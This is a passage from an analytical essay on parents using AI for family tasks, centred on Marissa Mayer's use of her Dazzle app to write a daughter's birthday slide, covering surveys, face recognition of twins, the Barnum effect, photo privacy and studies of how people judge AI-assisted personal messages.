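Stratton and Feinzaig both have money at stake. A Hearth display costs more than $600, and buyers also need a membership, which costs $9 a month if paid monthly. A promise to stay out of the relationship between parent and child is a good selling point, particularly in a week when another company was criticized for seeming to intrude on it. Stratton's evidence is also about people who chose to buy a calendar, who would naturally want help with scheduling. Feinzaig founded the investment firm Graham & Walker, which invests $25,000 to $400,000 in young companies in fields such as health, work and caregiving, according to the directory Waveup. She could profit if family AI became a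 large market, though Hinchliffe doesn't mention any stake in Hearth or Dazzle.

The idea is older than the row over Mayer. Slaughter and Patel Thompson (2024) argued that an AI assistant for caregivers would free up time for empathy and connection, and that people would learn which family activities should stay human by working out what to automate. Avni Patel Thompson runs Milo, a family assistant company backed by OpenAI, so she also has a commercial interest in the idea.

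Darby, who has no family app to promote, takes much the same position in *AI Shouldn’t Be Telling Your Kids Bedtime Stories*, a column for the parenting site Scary Mommy. She would let AI copy the school calendar into a planner and sort the grocery list by shop, but not make up a bedtime story. She argues that the child mostly wants a parent to stay and talk, so it doesn't matter if the princess's name changes halfway through. She also thinks that people who stop coming up with their own ideas eventually forget how.

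### What parents use AI for

Stratton was describing her customers, but parents in general don't seem to limit their use of AI to logistics. The most detailed figures come from *AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 US parents by Lurie Children's, a Chicago children's hospital. It found that 81% had used AI to help with parenting tasks. The most common uses were health or medical information (53%), meal planning or grocery lists (49%), advice on behaviour (43%), help with schoolwork (42%) and planning activities or crafts (37%). Meals and activities are part of running a household, but the other three uses are advice or teaching.

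The 81% may be too high. The hospital doesn't explain how it recruited the parents or whether it weighted their answers to match the population, and 65% of the parents were women. YouGov, an independent pollster, gives more detail about its methods. It ran two online polls of about 1,100 US adult citizens each between 31 March and 5 April 2026. Half of parents with children under 18 had used AI for health advice, and 34% had used it to help with homework. The health question wasn't limited to children's health, but these figures also suggest that many parents use AI for more than logistics.

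Parents are divided on whether they should ask AI tools for parenting advice. In a YouGov survey, 37% of parents called it a good idea and 40% called it a bad one. Among fathers, 42% called it a good idea, compared with 32% of mothers, and 28% of mothers were unsure. The margin of error was about four points for the whole sample and must be larger for parents alone, so the gap between mothers and fathers is uncertain.

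There seems to be no good survey of what parents would refuse to hand over to AI. Lurie Children's came closest by asking parents where they were most hesitant to rely on it, and 50% named discipline advice, 38% health or medical information and 37% emotional guidance. But parents can hesitate because the advice might be wrong, without believing that a parent should do the job. Health information was the most common use of AI, even though it ranked second among the sources of hesitation.

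Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,458 US parents of teenagers which uses of a chatbot they would accept for their own teen. About 80% were comfortable with their teen searching for information, but only 18% with their teen getting emotional support. These answers don't show what parents would be comfortable delegating to a chatbot themselves.

Some parents refuse to use AI for reasons unrelated to affection. In Scary Mommy's *Parenting Prompts*, an informal collection of responses, many parents objected to using AI for anything, citing its environmental impact, its mistakes or its training on other people's uncredited work. Others may keep quiet about using it. In the Lurie Children's survey, 33% of parents believed other parents would judge them for using AI, about twice the 16% who felt guilty about using it for parenting.

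### Four family jobs

Hinchliffe raised the main difficulty with the logistics-only view, which is that one person's grunt work "might be a meaningful part of parenthood for someone else". Parents do sort the jobs differently. Darby wants to keep both bedtime stories and emails from the parent-teacher association, though many people would call the emails administration. *From story time to stress relief* (Braun-Silva, 2025) quotes Alicia Robinson, a Chicago mother of two who has used AI for emails to teachers, birthday parties and bedtime stories. In Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025), Jane Alexander, whose company is building an AI companion for college admissions, says she wants a robot to do the dishes so that she can do the "higher order thinking" herself.

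It helps to ask whether a job is worth doing for its result, for the time spent doing it, or for what the effort shows the child.

Nearly all the value of filling out a school form lies in the result. The office needs the correct emergency contact and allergy information, and it makes no difference to a girl whether her father typed them or software copied them from last year's form. He should still check them, because a mistake about an allergy could be dangerous. The exception is a form that asks parents to describe their child, which is the same task as the birthday slide.

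Meal planning also matters mostly for its result, but companies that sell help with it disagree about how much to automate. In Hearth's *AI-Powered Family Tech*, parents write the week's dinners, photograph the list and approve the entries before they appear on the display. Patel Thompson, interviewed for Ipsos' *How AI can (maybe?) make parenting roles more equal*, wants AI to help choose the meals too. She carries the plan in her head, which makes it hard for her husband to take over the shopping. Her approach would save more work but also hand over some choices a child might notice, such as a favourite dinner after a bad day. A parent can add that dinner to a generated plan in seconds, so the family loses little.

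A birthday party theme is harder to classify. If the only aim is for the guests to have fun, an app's suggestion is as good as a magazine's. But a six-year-old may enjoy choosing between dinosaurs and space with her father more than the decorations, and a theme that fits her latest obsession shows her that he noticed it. A teenager like Mayer's son could choose for himself, leaving his mother mainly with the shopping. Garvey would drop the theme altogether, which saves more time than having AI choose one.

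The finished birthday slide has some value, because the class learns about a girl on her birthday. But if Garvey is right, most of its value lies in a parent writing it and in what the girl learns from that, which software can't supply.

Hinchliffe's difficulty therefore applies more to some kinds of value than to others. Nobody else can tell Darby that she shouldn't enjoy writing emails for the parent-teacher association, but how much a tribute means to a daughter depends largely on the daughter. Her mother may want help because she finds the slide tedious, but that doesn't make it matter less to the girl. She might even be more touched to learn that her mother hated writing it and did it anyway.

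Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence says in Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026) that one person's decision to use AI often affects the whole family.

### Where the line fails

The same task often involves both logistics and affection, as making the slide did. Under Stratton's rule, Mayer could have let Dazzle find the kindergarten projects and then written every bullet point herself, which would have addressed much of the criticism. But finding photos isn't purely clerical, because the photos found influence what a parent decides to say.

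Parents also learn about their children by handling family logistics. A mother who reads a whole school newsletter to find the date of a trip may discover what her son's class is reading. TechAcute's *Avni Patel Thompson* describes a TED talk in which Patel Thompson called such moments "productive friction", meaning small, meaningful interactions that look like inefficiencies. According to TwinMind's *Can AI Help with the Chaos of Family Life?*, an automated summary of the talk, investors suggested having Milo send birthday wishes to friends, but the idea felt wrong to her. She preferred to have Milo find a time for a playdate and then text the other parent herself.

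Her doubts carry some weight because her company would presumably have more to sell if it automated more. They also show why "logistics only" is hard to build into a product. Someone has to decide in advance which parts of a newsletter a parent would be sorry to miss, and a teacher's remark about a child's writing may appear next to a reminder about library books.

The same parent may also draw the line differently from one week to the next. In the TwinMind summary, Patel Thompson imagines a week with her husband travelling, the nanny ill and a product to launch, when she would want as much automation as she could get. *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (2026), a study of how parents share homework help, found that parents who were short of time used AI drafts with light edits, and that some exhausted parents asked for a "Full Handoff" of the tutoring.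 One father said that once the AI took over, he could "go do my own thing".

Feinzaig has little reason to object, since she wants parents to have time to rest. But helping with homework is also time spent with a child, and a rule that only parents should do it would be hardest on the most tired parents. Julia Freeland Fisher, of the Clayton Christensen Institute, told Axios that AI may be very useful to mothers but is also a way of telling them "that help is not on the way", by which she meant social or material support. A mother in the homework study seemed open to help from any source, saying "Anyone helping me share it would be fine."

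## What an app can learn about a child from a camera roll

Much of Mayer's defence depends on Dazzle having found something true about her daughter that would not otherwise have been on the slide. Many critics saw only generic praise. Mayer and her critics can both be right, because the three adjectives Dazzle gave are a very different kind of answer from the forgotten school projects it found.

### From an address book to an assistant

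Mayer has been trying for years to build software that infers details of a person's life from what is already on their phone. Sunshine released its first app, for address books, in November 2020. According to Fortune's *Marissa Mayer launches her first startup* (2020), the app merged duplicate entries and updated old ones using sources such as LinkedIn and email. In theory, it could detect that a friend had left a job and no longer had the office number.

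Shine, a photo-sharing app, followed in March 2024. It gathered people's pictures from a party or a trip into one album and dealt with near-duplicates. Mayer explained the change of direction in a Semafor interview, *Ex-Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer on her new photo app* (2024). She said that people have photos of those they are closest to, so AI can analyse a camera roll to work out "who you spend time with, when, where and why, at least in broad brushstrokes". She also described something close to Dazzle, saying that a chatbot would need information about a nephew's identity and age to suggest a birthday present for him. She expected a big step forward once language models could use personal information.

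Sunshine raised $20 million, according to eWeek's *Ex-Yahoo CEO’s AI Startup Dazzle Raises $8M*, but its contacts app had only about 1,000 downloads on Google Play, according to SiliconANGLE's *Dazzle, a new AI startup led by Marissa Mayer, raises $8M* (2025). That count excludes iPhones, where the app first appeared. When Mayer closed Sunshine in 2025, its investors received 10% of Dazzle AI. The venture capitalist Kirsten Green led Dazzle's seed round that December, and Mayer also invested her own money.

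When SiliconANGLE reported the funding round, Dazzle AI was still advertising for an iPhone developer and an AI researcher. Mayer seems to have made the slide at about that time, nine months before the public launch. Nearly everything outsiders know about Dazzle is about the launched app, which gives only a rough idea of the prototype that described her daughter.

### From photos to answers

SecurityLab's *Думаете, галерея просто хранит фото?* (2026), a Russian report based on the company's announcement and privacy policy, gives the fullest account of the launched app. Users first choose whether to give Dazzle their whole photo library, selected pictures or nothing. The company may process both the images and their metadata, the information a phone stores with each picture, such as the time and place.

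Dazzle then looks for places, activities, foods, clothes, objects and people that recur. To make the photos searchable, it also turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. Similar pictures get similar numbers, so a search for "school project" could turn up a photo of a cardboard model that nobody had labelled.

Dazzle uses these patterns to build a profile of its user. Pageau says it is supposed to learn things such as the user's style, interests, hobbies, travel and "people who matter", and The Week called the result a "detailed dossier". The app uses this profile to suggest restaurants, presents and trips. It can also turn a recent photo into a task, as with the picture of the cleats, for example by searching for someone to fix a broken door. It also tries to work out why the user saved a screenshot.

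The company doesn't seem to have described how Dazzle gets from photos to a statement about someone's character. Most systems of this kind turn the question into a search, pick out the photos that match best, and pass those photos, or written descriptions of them, to a language model that drafts a reply. For the slide, Dazzle would have had to extract the request from the teachers' email, find pictures of the right girl and ask a model what they suggested about her.

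That model probably came from another company. Mayer told Semafor in 2024 that Sunshine chose among existing foundation models and fine-tuned them (trained them further) for its own purposes. According to SecurityLab, outside suppliers of cloud and AI services also handle some of Dazzle's processing.

If this is roughly how the prototype worked, the language model received only a selection of the family's photos, and the request determined the tone of its answer. A model asked what makes a girl special will generate something nice about her, however much or little the search found.

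Outsiders have done little testing of Dazzle. In one demonstration, it identified from Mayer's camera roll that her family liked escape rooms and suggested new ones. This shows that it can spot a repeated activity, but a founder's demonstration using her own photos is not a demanding test. In a more revealing test by TechCrunch at launch, SecurityLab reports, Dazzle recalled a trip from four years earlier but failed to take into account that the user's child could already roller-skate.

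A parent would hardly make that mistake, but software could, because children change quickly and a camera roll mostly shows what they used to be like. It also has gaps. A father may take forty pictures at a birthday party and none on the afternoon when his son finally stays upright on skates. Mayer's photos would mostly show her daughter when Mayer was there and thought to take a picture, so Dazzle had little chance of learning what the girl was like at school or alone with her sister.

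### Telling identical twins apart

Face recognition software usually uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers. Engineers train the network on photos of many people until photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. To decide whether two faces belong to the same person, the software checks whether the distance between their lists falls below a threshold. CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition software, explains in *Facial Recognition iPhone* (2026) how Apple's Photos app uses the same idea to sort a library. The app groups similar lists and treats each group as a likely person.

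Identical twins are hard to separate this way because a change in light, expression or age can alter one girl's numbers by more than the difference between hers and her sister's. A threshold loose enough to keep all of one girl's photos together will also let in many of her sister's. With a stricter threshold, the software may label each girl's photos as several different people.

Face recognition in everyday products can confuse twins. CaraComp's *Face Recognition iPhone* (2026) reports that early testers of Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by scanning its owner's face, found twins who could open each other's phones. The Daily Dot's *Twin Says Gym Facial Recognition Mistakes Her for Sister* (2026) covers a viral video in which a woman says she gets into a gym on her identical twin's profile. Apple puts the chance of a random stranger unlocking someone's phone at less than one in a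 million, but warns that the risk is higher for twins and for children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Mayer's daughters were twins under 13.

Formal tests have found the same weakness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known evaluations of face recognition, published a study of twins in 2022. At settings strict enough to tell strangers apart, the algorithms generally accepted one identical twin as the other. *Double Trouble* (Paone et al., 2014) tested seven algorithms on more than 24,000 images of identical twins, some taken a year after the first session. Every algorithm found twins significantly harder to distinguish than other people, whatever the conditions. Identical twins do have visible differences, though. Biswas and colleagues (2011) asked people whether pairs of photos showed one person or two twins. People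 did better than the software they were compared with, improved when they had more time, and seemed to look for moles and scars.

Mayer therefore had good reason to expect Dazzle to struggle. But a family's photo library contains many clues that NIST's tests leave out. One twin may have had a fringe for a year, worn a green coat, or lost a front tooth a few months before her sister did. Apple's engineers wrote in 2021 that the Photos app compares people's upper bodies as well as their faces, because people usually wear the same clothes throughout an event. Dates and places also help. If only one girl went to a pottery class on Thursdays, a photo taken there on a Thursday is probably of her.

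Written text would help an app most. Dazzle seems to have had some, since it is hard to see how software could tell from appearance alone what the snake device was for or which animal the playground was meant for. Perhaps the photo included a label, which could easily have given the girl's name too, or the camera roll held a screenshot of a teacher's message. Mayer could also have supplied the explanation herself once she saw the picture.

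SecurityLab reports that Dazzle AI's privacy policy denies creating biometric identifiers from users' photos. If that was already true of the prototype, it presumably didn't store a numerical template of each girl's face, which is the usual way to recognize a person across a photo library. Google is more open about its own use of face data. Its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* lists face groups, and the names attached to them, among the information that its photo assistant uses.

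The denial doesn't prove that Dazzle ignored faces. A general AI model can compare two pictures without keeping a template, and the legal term "biometric identifier" may cover less than most readers would assume. Even so, context seems a likelier explanation than a face-recognition breakthrough by a small startup that was still looking for an AI researcher.

Mayer could fairly easily test whether Dazzle tells the twins apart by their faces or by context. She could take 100 photos that each show one twin alone, crop them to the face, remove the dates and locations, and ask Dazzle which girl is in each. Then she could repeat the test with the original photos. About 50 correct answers on the cropped faces and 90 on the originals would mean that Dazzle was relying on context. That would make its success less surprising, but it would be just as useful to a mother who only wants pictures of the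 right child.

### Three adjectives and two projects

Even if an app picks out the right girl's photos, it may not describe her well. "Empathetic, creative and an animal lover" would please most parents of a ten-year-old, and most of them could think of some evidence for it.

The psychologist Bertram Forer showed how easily such descriptions persuade people. In an experiment published in 1949, he gave 39 students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same 13 statements, telling each student that the sketch was based on their answers. He had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. One of them read, "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated how well the sketch described them at about 4.3 on average, and they accepted an average of about ten of the 13 statements as true. Psychologists now call this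 the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

People are especially likely to accept a description when they think someone wrote it for them. C. R. Snyder found in 1974 that people rated a horoscope as more accurate when they believed it used their exact date of birth, although everyone received the same text. Parents may similarly put too much trust in the answer of an assistant that has just searched thousands of their family photos.

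Unlike Forer's students, who judged descriptions of themselves, Mayer was judging a description of a daughter she knows well, so she would presumably have noticed if it was wrong. But even if the adjectives were accurate, the Barnum effect makes her recognising them poor evidence that Dazzle had learned anything particular about the girl.

Photos could also support some of the three words better than others. Pictures of a girl with dogs, ponies and a drawing of a sand cat are decent evidence that she loves animals. Craft projects are some evidence that she is creative, though kindergartens have every child make things. Empathy is much harder to show in a photo. A picture of a girl hugging her crying sister might show it, but an adult may have told her to do it. Unless the camera roll contained a school report or a message about her kindness, "empathetic" was probably a guess.

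The Barnum effect can't explain the projects in Dazzle's answer. Very few children have designed something to take the venom out of snakes, and if Dazzle had wrongly said that a girl had, her mother could have rejected it at once. This part of the answer contained real information about one child, and it's the best reason to think Mayer got more from Dazzle than she could have from a horoscope.

By Mayer's account, Dazzle not only found photos of the projects but also connected them to what the girl is like now. The Barnum effect could apply again here. A language model that has already labeled her an "animal lover" can present the snake device as a sign of concern for snakes, but it could use the same device just as easily to support "budding engineer" or "safety-conscious". The connection Dazzle made may be right, but Mayer's account doesn't show that the app could have failed to find one.

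A classroom experiment could test whether Dazzle's descriptions are informative or just flattering. With parents' permission, Dazzle would describe each of 20 children from their family's photos. Researchers would remove the names and ask a teacher to match the descriptions to the children. A teacher who guessed at random would get one right on average, and four or more right only about 2% of the time. Ideally, the teacher wouldn't have seen the children's old projects, because a project mentioned in a description would be easier to recognise than a child's personality.

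The experiment would need two other sets of descriptions for comparison, one written by a language model given only each child's age and sex, and one written by the parents without help. If the teacher matched Dazzle's adjectives no better than the language model's, the photos would have added nothing useful. If Dazzle did as well as the parents, Mayer could offer her critics much better evidence than her husband's astonishment.

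A harder version of the test would use twin girls. Dazzle would describe both, and someone who knew them well would match each description to a girl. One pair proves little, because a guess is right half the time. With ten pairs, the chance of guessing at least nine correctly is only about 1%.

The slide could fail these tests and still be true. A girl who loves animals may be happy to have her mother mention it, even if her classmates love them too. But the school had asked what made her special, and a description that fits half the class doesn't help much in answering that.

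### What a parent can agree to

The more Dazzle can learn about a child, the more it matters who else gets the information. Mayer told Fortune that Dazzle immediately discards sensitive images, as Gerut reported. The policy, as SecurityLab summarises it, is more cautious. The company tries to recognise sensitive material automatically, and deletes a picture from its servers if the software flags it. So a sensitive picture may reach the servers first, and whether it is then deleted depends on the software. SecurityLab doesn't report how often the software makes mistakes, or whether an ordinary picture of a child in the bath or at the doctor's would count as sensitive.

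The company also says it doesn't sell personal data, share it for targeted advertising or let anyone use it to train public models. Its contracts forbid the outside AI suppliers from training on the personal data they receive. The company promises to erase any photo a user deletes, along with the vectors made from it. After someone closes an account, copies can remain for a while in encrypted backups.

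These promises are reasonable, and similar to Google's statement that it doesn't use personal data from Google Photos to train generative AI models outside that product. But parents have no easy way to check that Dazzle keeps its promises. It's also unclear whether deleting a photo removes what Dazzle has concluded from it, so "loves horses" might stay in a mother's profile after she deletes a picture of her daughter at a riding lesson.

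An app's conclusions about a child can also be shared more widely than the photos themselves. Dazzle connects to other companies' AI agents, including Claude and Codex, so that they can use the personal context it has drawn from the camera roll. This could help a mother who wants one of them to plan a birthday party. But once another service has the information, that service's rules apply, and deleting the photo from Dazzle may not delete what the service has kept.

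In the Semafor interview, Mayer argued that people will give up some privacy if the service is useful enough. She compared it to getting a driving licence, for which people tell the state their height, weight and address because they want to drive. She added that users must not be misled and should be free to make that trade. This is a good argument about adults and their own data, but it's weaker for a camera roll, because the photos often show people other than the user who agreed to share them.

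US law mostly leaves this decision to parents. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers information that online services collect from children under 13, not what a parent tells a service about a child. Illinois has a stricter law on biometric data, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, but a parent can give that consent for a child. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under that law over its photo-tagging feature, so a company that handles family photos has a strong reason to say that it creates no biometric identifiers.

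Consent is a bigger problem for other people's children. A mother's camera roll is likely to include classmates at a party, cousins on holiday and a football team, and she can't consent on behalf of their parents. CaraComp describes a lawsuit against Apple over the index of faces that the Photos app builds from everyone a user photographs, and argues that keeping the index on the phone is not the same as having those people's consent. The objection applies more strongly to a service that copies the photos to its own servers, even if it never makes a face index.

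A parent could give Dazzle only selected photos and leave out any that show other families. Sorting ten years of pictures that way would take a long evening, and few people are likely to do it, since the app is meant to spare them that sort of work. A parent could also leave out photos of her own daughter, but Dazzle could not then produce a description of her like the one on the slide.

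## How people judge personal words written with AI

Garvey, in The Alpena News, and many other critics assumed that even an accurate description of a girl may be worth less to her if software helped to write it. Psychologists have tested this assumption, usually by showing people a message, telling them who or what helped with it, and asking what they think of the sender. The results mostly support the critics, but people often seem to object about as much to help from another person, and most of the experiments involve strangers or imagined friends.

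### Help from a machine and help from a person

*Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (Liu, Kang and Wei, 2023) describes an early experiment that gave 208 people hypothetical scenarios about a friend who had help with a message. The experiment was based on equity theory, which holds that people are happier in a relationship when both sides put in similar effort. On this theory, participants should be less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of it if AI made the friend seem to try less hard.

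Participants thought that a friend who used AI had made less effort than one who wrote the message alone, according to Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023). But the experiment also included a friend who got help from another person. *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023), a notice from Liu's department, reports no significant difference between the two kinds of help in perceived effort, satisfaction with the friendship, uncertainty about it, or how appropriate the help seemed.

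In *What if I Use Help for This?*, the same three researchers (Wei, Kang and Liu, 2023) listed 25 things that friends do for each other and asked 114 Americans about three each. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how inappropriate it would be for a close friend to get help with the task from an AI system or from people in an online community such as Reddit. Writing a birthday card scored 5.14 for AI help and 5.09 for human help, both among the highest on the list. Choosing a birthday present scored only 3.80 and 3.27. Participants generally minded help more when they thought a task called for sincerity and personal judgement.

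Only 10 to 16 people rated each task, so the card's true score could easily be a point higher or lower. The questions about AI and about people also had almost identical wording, which makes raters more likely to give similar answers.

*The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. Its 120 participants read a short note that a woman in hospital had received with flowers from her friend Roberta. The woman either had just had a baby or was terminally ill. Participants rated the note on a five-point scale, learned that Roberta had written it herself, used ChatGPT, or asked the florist to write it, and then rated it again.

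| Who wrote the note | Authenticity before | Authenticity after | Respect before | Respect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83 | 4.35 | 4.42 | 4.22 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 2.08 | 4.42 | 3.40 |
| The florist | 3.80 | 2.15 | 4.35 | 3.60 |

Dorigoni and Giardino describe the drops for ChatGPT as the steepest, but they did not differ significantly from those for the florist. With 40 people in each group, the true gap in authenticity between the ChatGPT and florist notes could be about half a point in either direction. Both notes scored about two points below the one Roberta wrote herself.

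These results make it harder to explain the backlash as simple dislike of AI, since people also think less of a friend who has a florist write a card. But a florist and a Reddit user know nothing about the person who will read the message, and none of these experiments included a helper who does, such as a grandmother. Dazzle is an unusual case because it had the family's photos but no affection for the girl.

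### Love letters and computer code

People also judge AI use differently depending on the task. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants. The tasks ranged from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants tended to think less of people who used AI and of the work they produced with it. They were hardest on people who used it for personal messages, seeing them as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy.

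One comparison resembled Mayer's account of what she did. It involved someone who used AI for ideas and feedback, didn't copy its text word for word, and was open about using it, which the researchers treated as a best case. Gonzales explains in *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul* that participants still rated this person as less moral, warm and authentic than someone who used no AI when the task was a love letter, an apology or vows. When the task was computer code or a dinner recipe, they didn't rate the person as less moral or warm.

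*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how much the amount of AI help matters. In the study, 261 people in Japan each read four texts and rated the author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, and asked for new ratings. AI had written all the texts, with minor human corrections, so the stated share was unrelated to the quality of the writing.

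The author's ratings fell further as the stated AI share rose. They fell more for personal writing, such as a letter of thanks or a message to a friend in hospital, than for factual writing. The difference was roughly half a point on a seven-point scale for both caring and likability. For caring, this difference didn't reliably grow with the AI share, which suggests that even a little AI help can make someone seem less caring in a personal letter. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology that was supposedly only 10% AI.

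Readers distinguished assistance from replacement when they explained their ratings. Of the 103 comments complaining about a lack of effort or independence, 77 were about texts supposedly at least half written by AI. Most comments that called the help appropriate were about texts with a smaller AI share. One reader liked the idea that AI had handled the technical side while the human "handled the emotional side". People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more tolerant.

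The size of these losses is uncertain because asking people the same questions again right after a disclosure suggests to them that their answers should change. Dorigoni and Giardino's design has this problem too. It is less of a concern in experiments that give each person only one version of events.

### The same words under two labels

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) used that kind of design in much of *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which covered nine studies and 6,282 people. In one study, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants thought it came from another participant and others thought it came from an AI.

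Participants found the replies more empathic when they believed a person had written them, by 0.34 standard deviations according to Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a "human" reply would be higher than one of an "AI" reply about 60% of the time. The difference is real but modest, and many people in the AI group were still happy with their replies. Zhao repeated the study for a class project with a newer model and found a somewhat larger difference, 0.47 standard deviations, among 272 people.

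In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants preferred replies labeled as human when the replies expressed shared feeling or concern, but gave similar ratings under either label when the researchers had the AI focus on showing that it understood the person's feelings. Given a choice, many people would wait for a human reply, and some chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, even though they would get no answer.

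Rubin's team also looked at a situation closer to undisclosed help, in which some participants who thought a person had written to them suspected that the person had used AI. These participants felt less empathy and support in the reply. It's not clear which caused the other, because the researchers didn't decide who would be suspicious, and a reply that seems cold may make the reader suspect AI. Zhao found no significant link between suspicion and perceived empathy, but had far fewer participants.

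All these comparisons keep the words the same, but in everyday life AI changes the words, often for the better. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research by Ong and colleagues (2026), concludes that people tend to rate AI's language as more empathic than humans' language, but mark it down when they think it came from AI. The better wording can outweigh the label, as it did in the experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), where people preferred AI's replies even when they knew AI had written them.

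*Human 2.0?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which people got AI suggestions while replying to someone who wanted emotional support. Their replies became more empathic than a control group's, especially if they had struggled at first. This result gives some support to the father who finds praise difficult. A child might prefer a warm tribute written with help to a stiff one written without it.

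But the research on empathy mostly concerns strangers, and often an AI that replies on its own behalf. A daughter expects her mother to have spent years getting to know her, which nobody expects of a chatbot, so an AI label could do more harm on a birthday slide than in Rubin's experiments, even if the words are better.

### Effort, authenticity and care

Researchers usually explain the penalty by saying that a message may lose value because it took little effort, because it doesn't express the sender's own thoughts, or because using AI suggests that the sender doesn't care much about the recipient. These explanations are hard to separate, since a friend who copies a note from ChatGPT both saves effort and sends words that aren't their own.

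Claessens and colleagues found that participants thought people made less effort when they used AI for either love letters or recipes, but thought them less warm only when the task was personal. So low effort makes someone seem cold only in tasks where people treat effort as evidence of affection. The researchers similarly conclude that people infer from the reduced effort that the words are less authentic and that the person cares less about the task.

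Participants found the florist's note much less genuine than the same words from Roberta, even though a human wrote it. They seem to have minded that Roberta hadn't written the note herself, whether a person or an AI wrote it instead. But asking the florist also saved her some effort, so the result can't show how much her not writing the note and her reduced effort each mattered.

Researchers could vary the time spent on a message separately from the source of its words. For example, one friend might spend an hour working on a birthday message with AI, while another writes one alone in two minutes. If people preferred the message that took an hour, effort would matter more to them than who supplied the words. That would also be useful evidence about Mayer, whose critics assumed that using Dazzle meant giving her daughter less thought.

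People often have to guess how much effort a writer made from the message itself. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which Lev-Ari compared 50 apologies on social media with other posts by the same people. The apologies were much longer and used slightly longer words, which Lev-Ari suggests may signal effort. A language model can produce a long apology in seconds, so length is now a less reliable sign of effort. Readers may therefore pay more attention to how someone wrote the message.

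People can be impressed by words written with AI, and they do not always see its involvement as a sign of low effort. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants in one study thought that AI had put slightly more effort into its replies than humans had. Those who saw more effort in a reply also felt more empathy in it, but this is only a correlation, and someone who liked a reply may simply have rated everything about it highly.

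Most people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw using AI for advice on personal communication as evidence that someone was trying to develop or keep up a relationship, though a few thought it was insincere. One woman, Amy, said she would feel better knowing that the other person was "taking our conversation seriously". All the interviewees had used AI in this way themselves, so they were probably more forgiving than average. They were also talking about people who wanted to handle a relationship better, rather than people who had AI write a letter to get it over with.

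Writers make a similar distinction about their own work. *PeerPen* (2026) describes an AI tool for people who reply to others in online mental health communities. Users' sense that a reply was theirs depended more on who had started and directed the writing than on how much of the text came from AI. Even users who liked the tool wondered how recipients would react if they knew about it. A recipient may know that AI was involved without knowing how much thought the writer put into the message.

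### Where the birthday slide fits

Critics who knew only the profile's version were reacting to something close to full outsourcing, which people judge most harshly. With Mayer's own points added, the story is closer to the kind of AI use that people judged least harshly in Claessens and colleagues' experiments. That should have won her some sympathy, but the results suggest that people would still think less of her than of a mother who wrote the slide alone.

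Mayer's explanation that she was testing a prototype may not have helped much. Claessens and colleagues found that people thought less of someone who used AI for a personal task, even when that person gave a good reason. A product test might be a worse reason than most, since it suggests that her attention was partly on the app.

The research also fits people's focus on the slide rather than the pool party in the same profile. Planning a party is a more practical task, and people are more accepting of AI for practical tasks. The slide may also have drawn more attention because it came first in the profile.

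The experiments mainly test help with wording, but Dazzle also helped with facts, such as the forgotten kindergarten projects. Loving quotes Mayer as saying, "I wanted to see what deeper threads it might find." Rubin's participants cared little whether a reply that showed understanding came from a person or an AI. Similarly, people might accept an app that finds an old project but dislike one that calls a girl empathetic. None of the experiments described here tested that.

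Mayer's husband admired the slide before he learned about Dazzle, so he was in much the same position as the participants in Dorigoni and Giardino's experiment. Learning about the AI made a note seem far less authentic to them, but by Mayer's account he was impressed. He had reasons to react differently from a stranger, since he knew how well she knew their daughter and the photos were of his own family. He may also have had reservations that she didn't mention.

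Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that participants thought less of people who used AI for personal messages, even when those people were honest about it and the writing was good. This gives senders a reason to hide their use of AI, but hiding it can be uncomfortable. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people imagined using AI to write emotional messages to loved ones. The researchers link the guilt these messages provoked to presenting the words as one's own.

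Mayer avoided that problem with her husband by telling him she had used AI, and she later said so publicly. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the teachers, the class or her daughter at the time. The daughter's view matters more than a newspaper reader's, but the experiments are least informative about hers.

### When people know each other

The participants in the experiments described here were adults, and researchers seem not to have tested how children react when a parent uses AI to praise them. A ten-year-old might not care who thought of "animal lover", or might care more than an adult would. There also seem to be no comparable experiments on eulogies or on letters from parents to their children. The closest are on apologies, in which the writer has to prove they are sorry, and wedding vows, which are a promise. Both demand more of the writer than a birthday slide does.

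Participants in these studies also know very little about the person they are judging. If they know only that a man used ChatGPT for a love letter, that will affect their opinion of him. Mayer's daughter has known her for ten years and has much better evidence of whether her mother pays attention. A slide made with AI might hardly change her mind, or it might confirm something she already felt.

A poor rating also doesn't show that anyone would act differently afterwards. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), a study of workplaces, notes that researchers have established that workers tend to think badly of colleagues who use AI, but have done little work on how people then treat each other. Liu, Kang and Wei measured satisfaction with a friendship, which is closer to what matters, but the friendship was imaginary.

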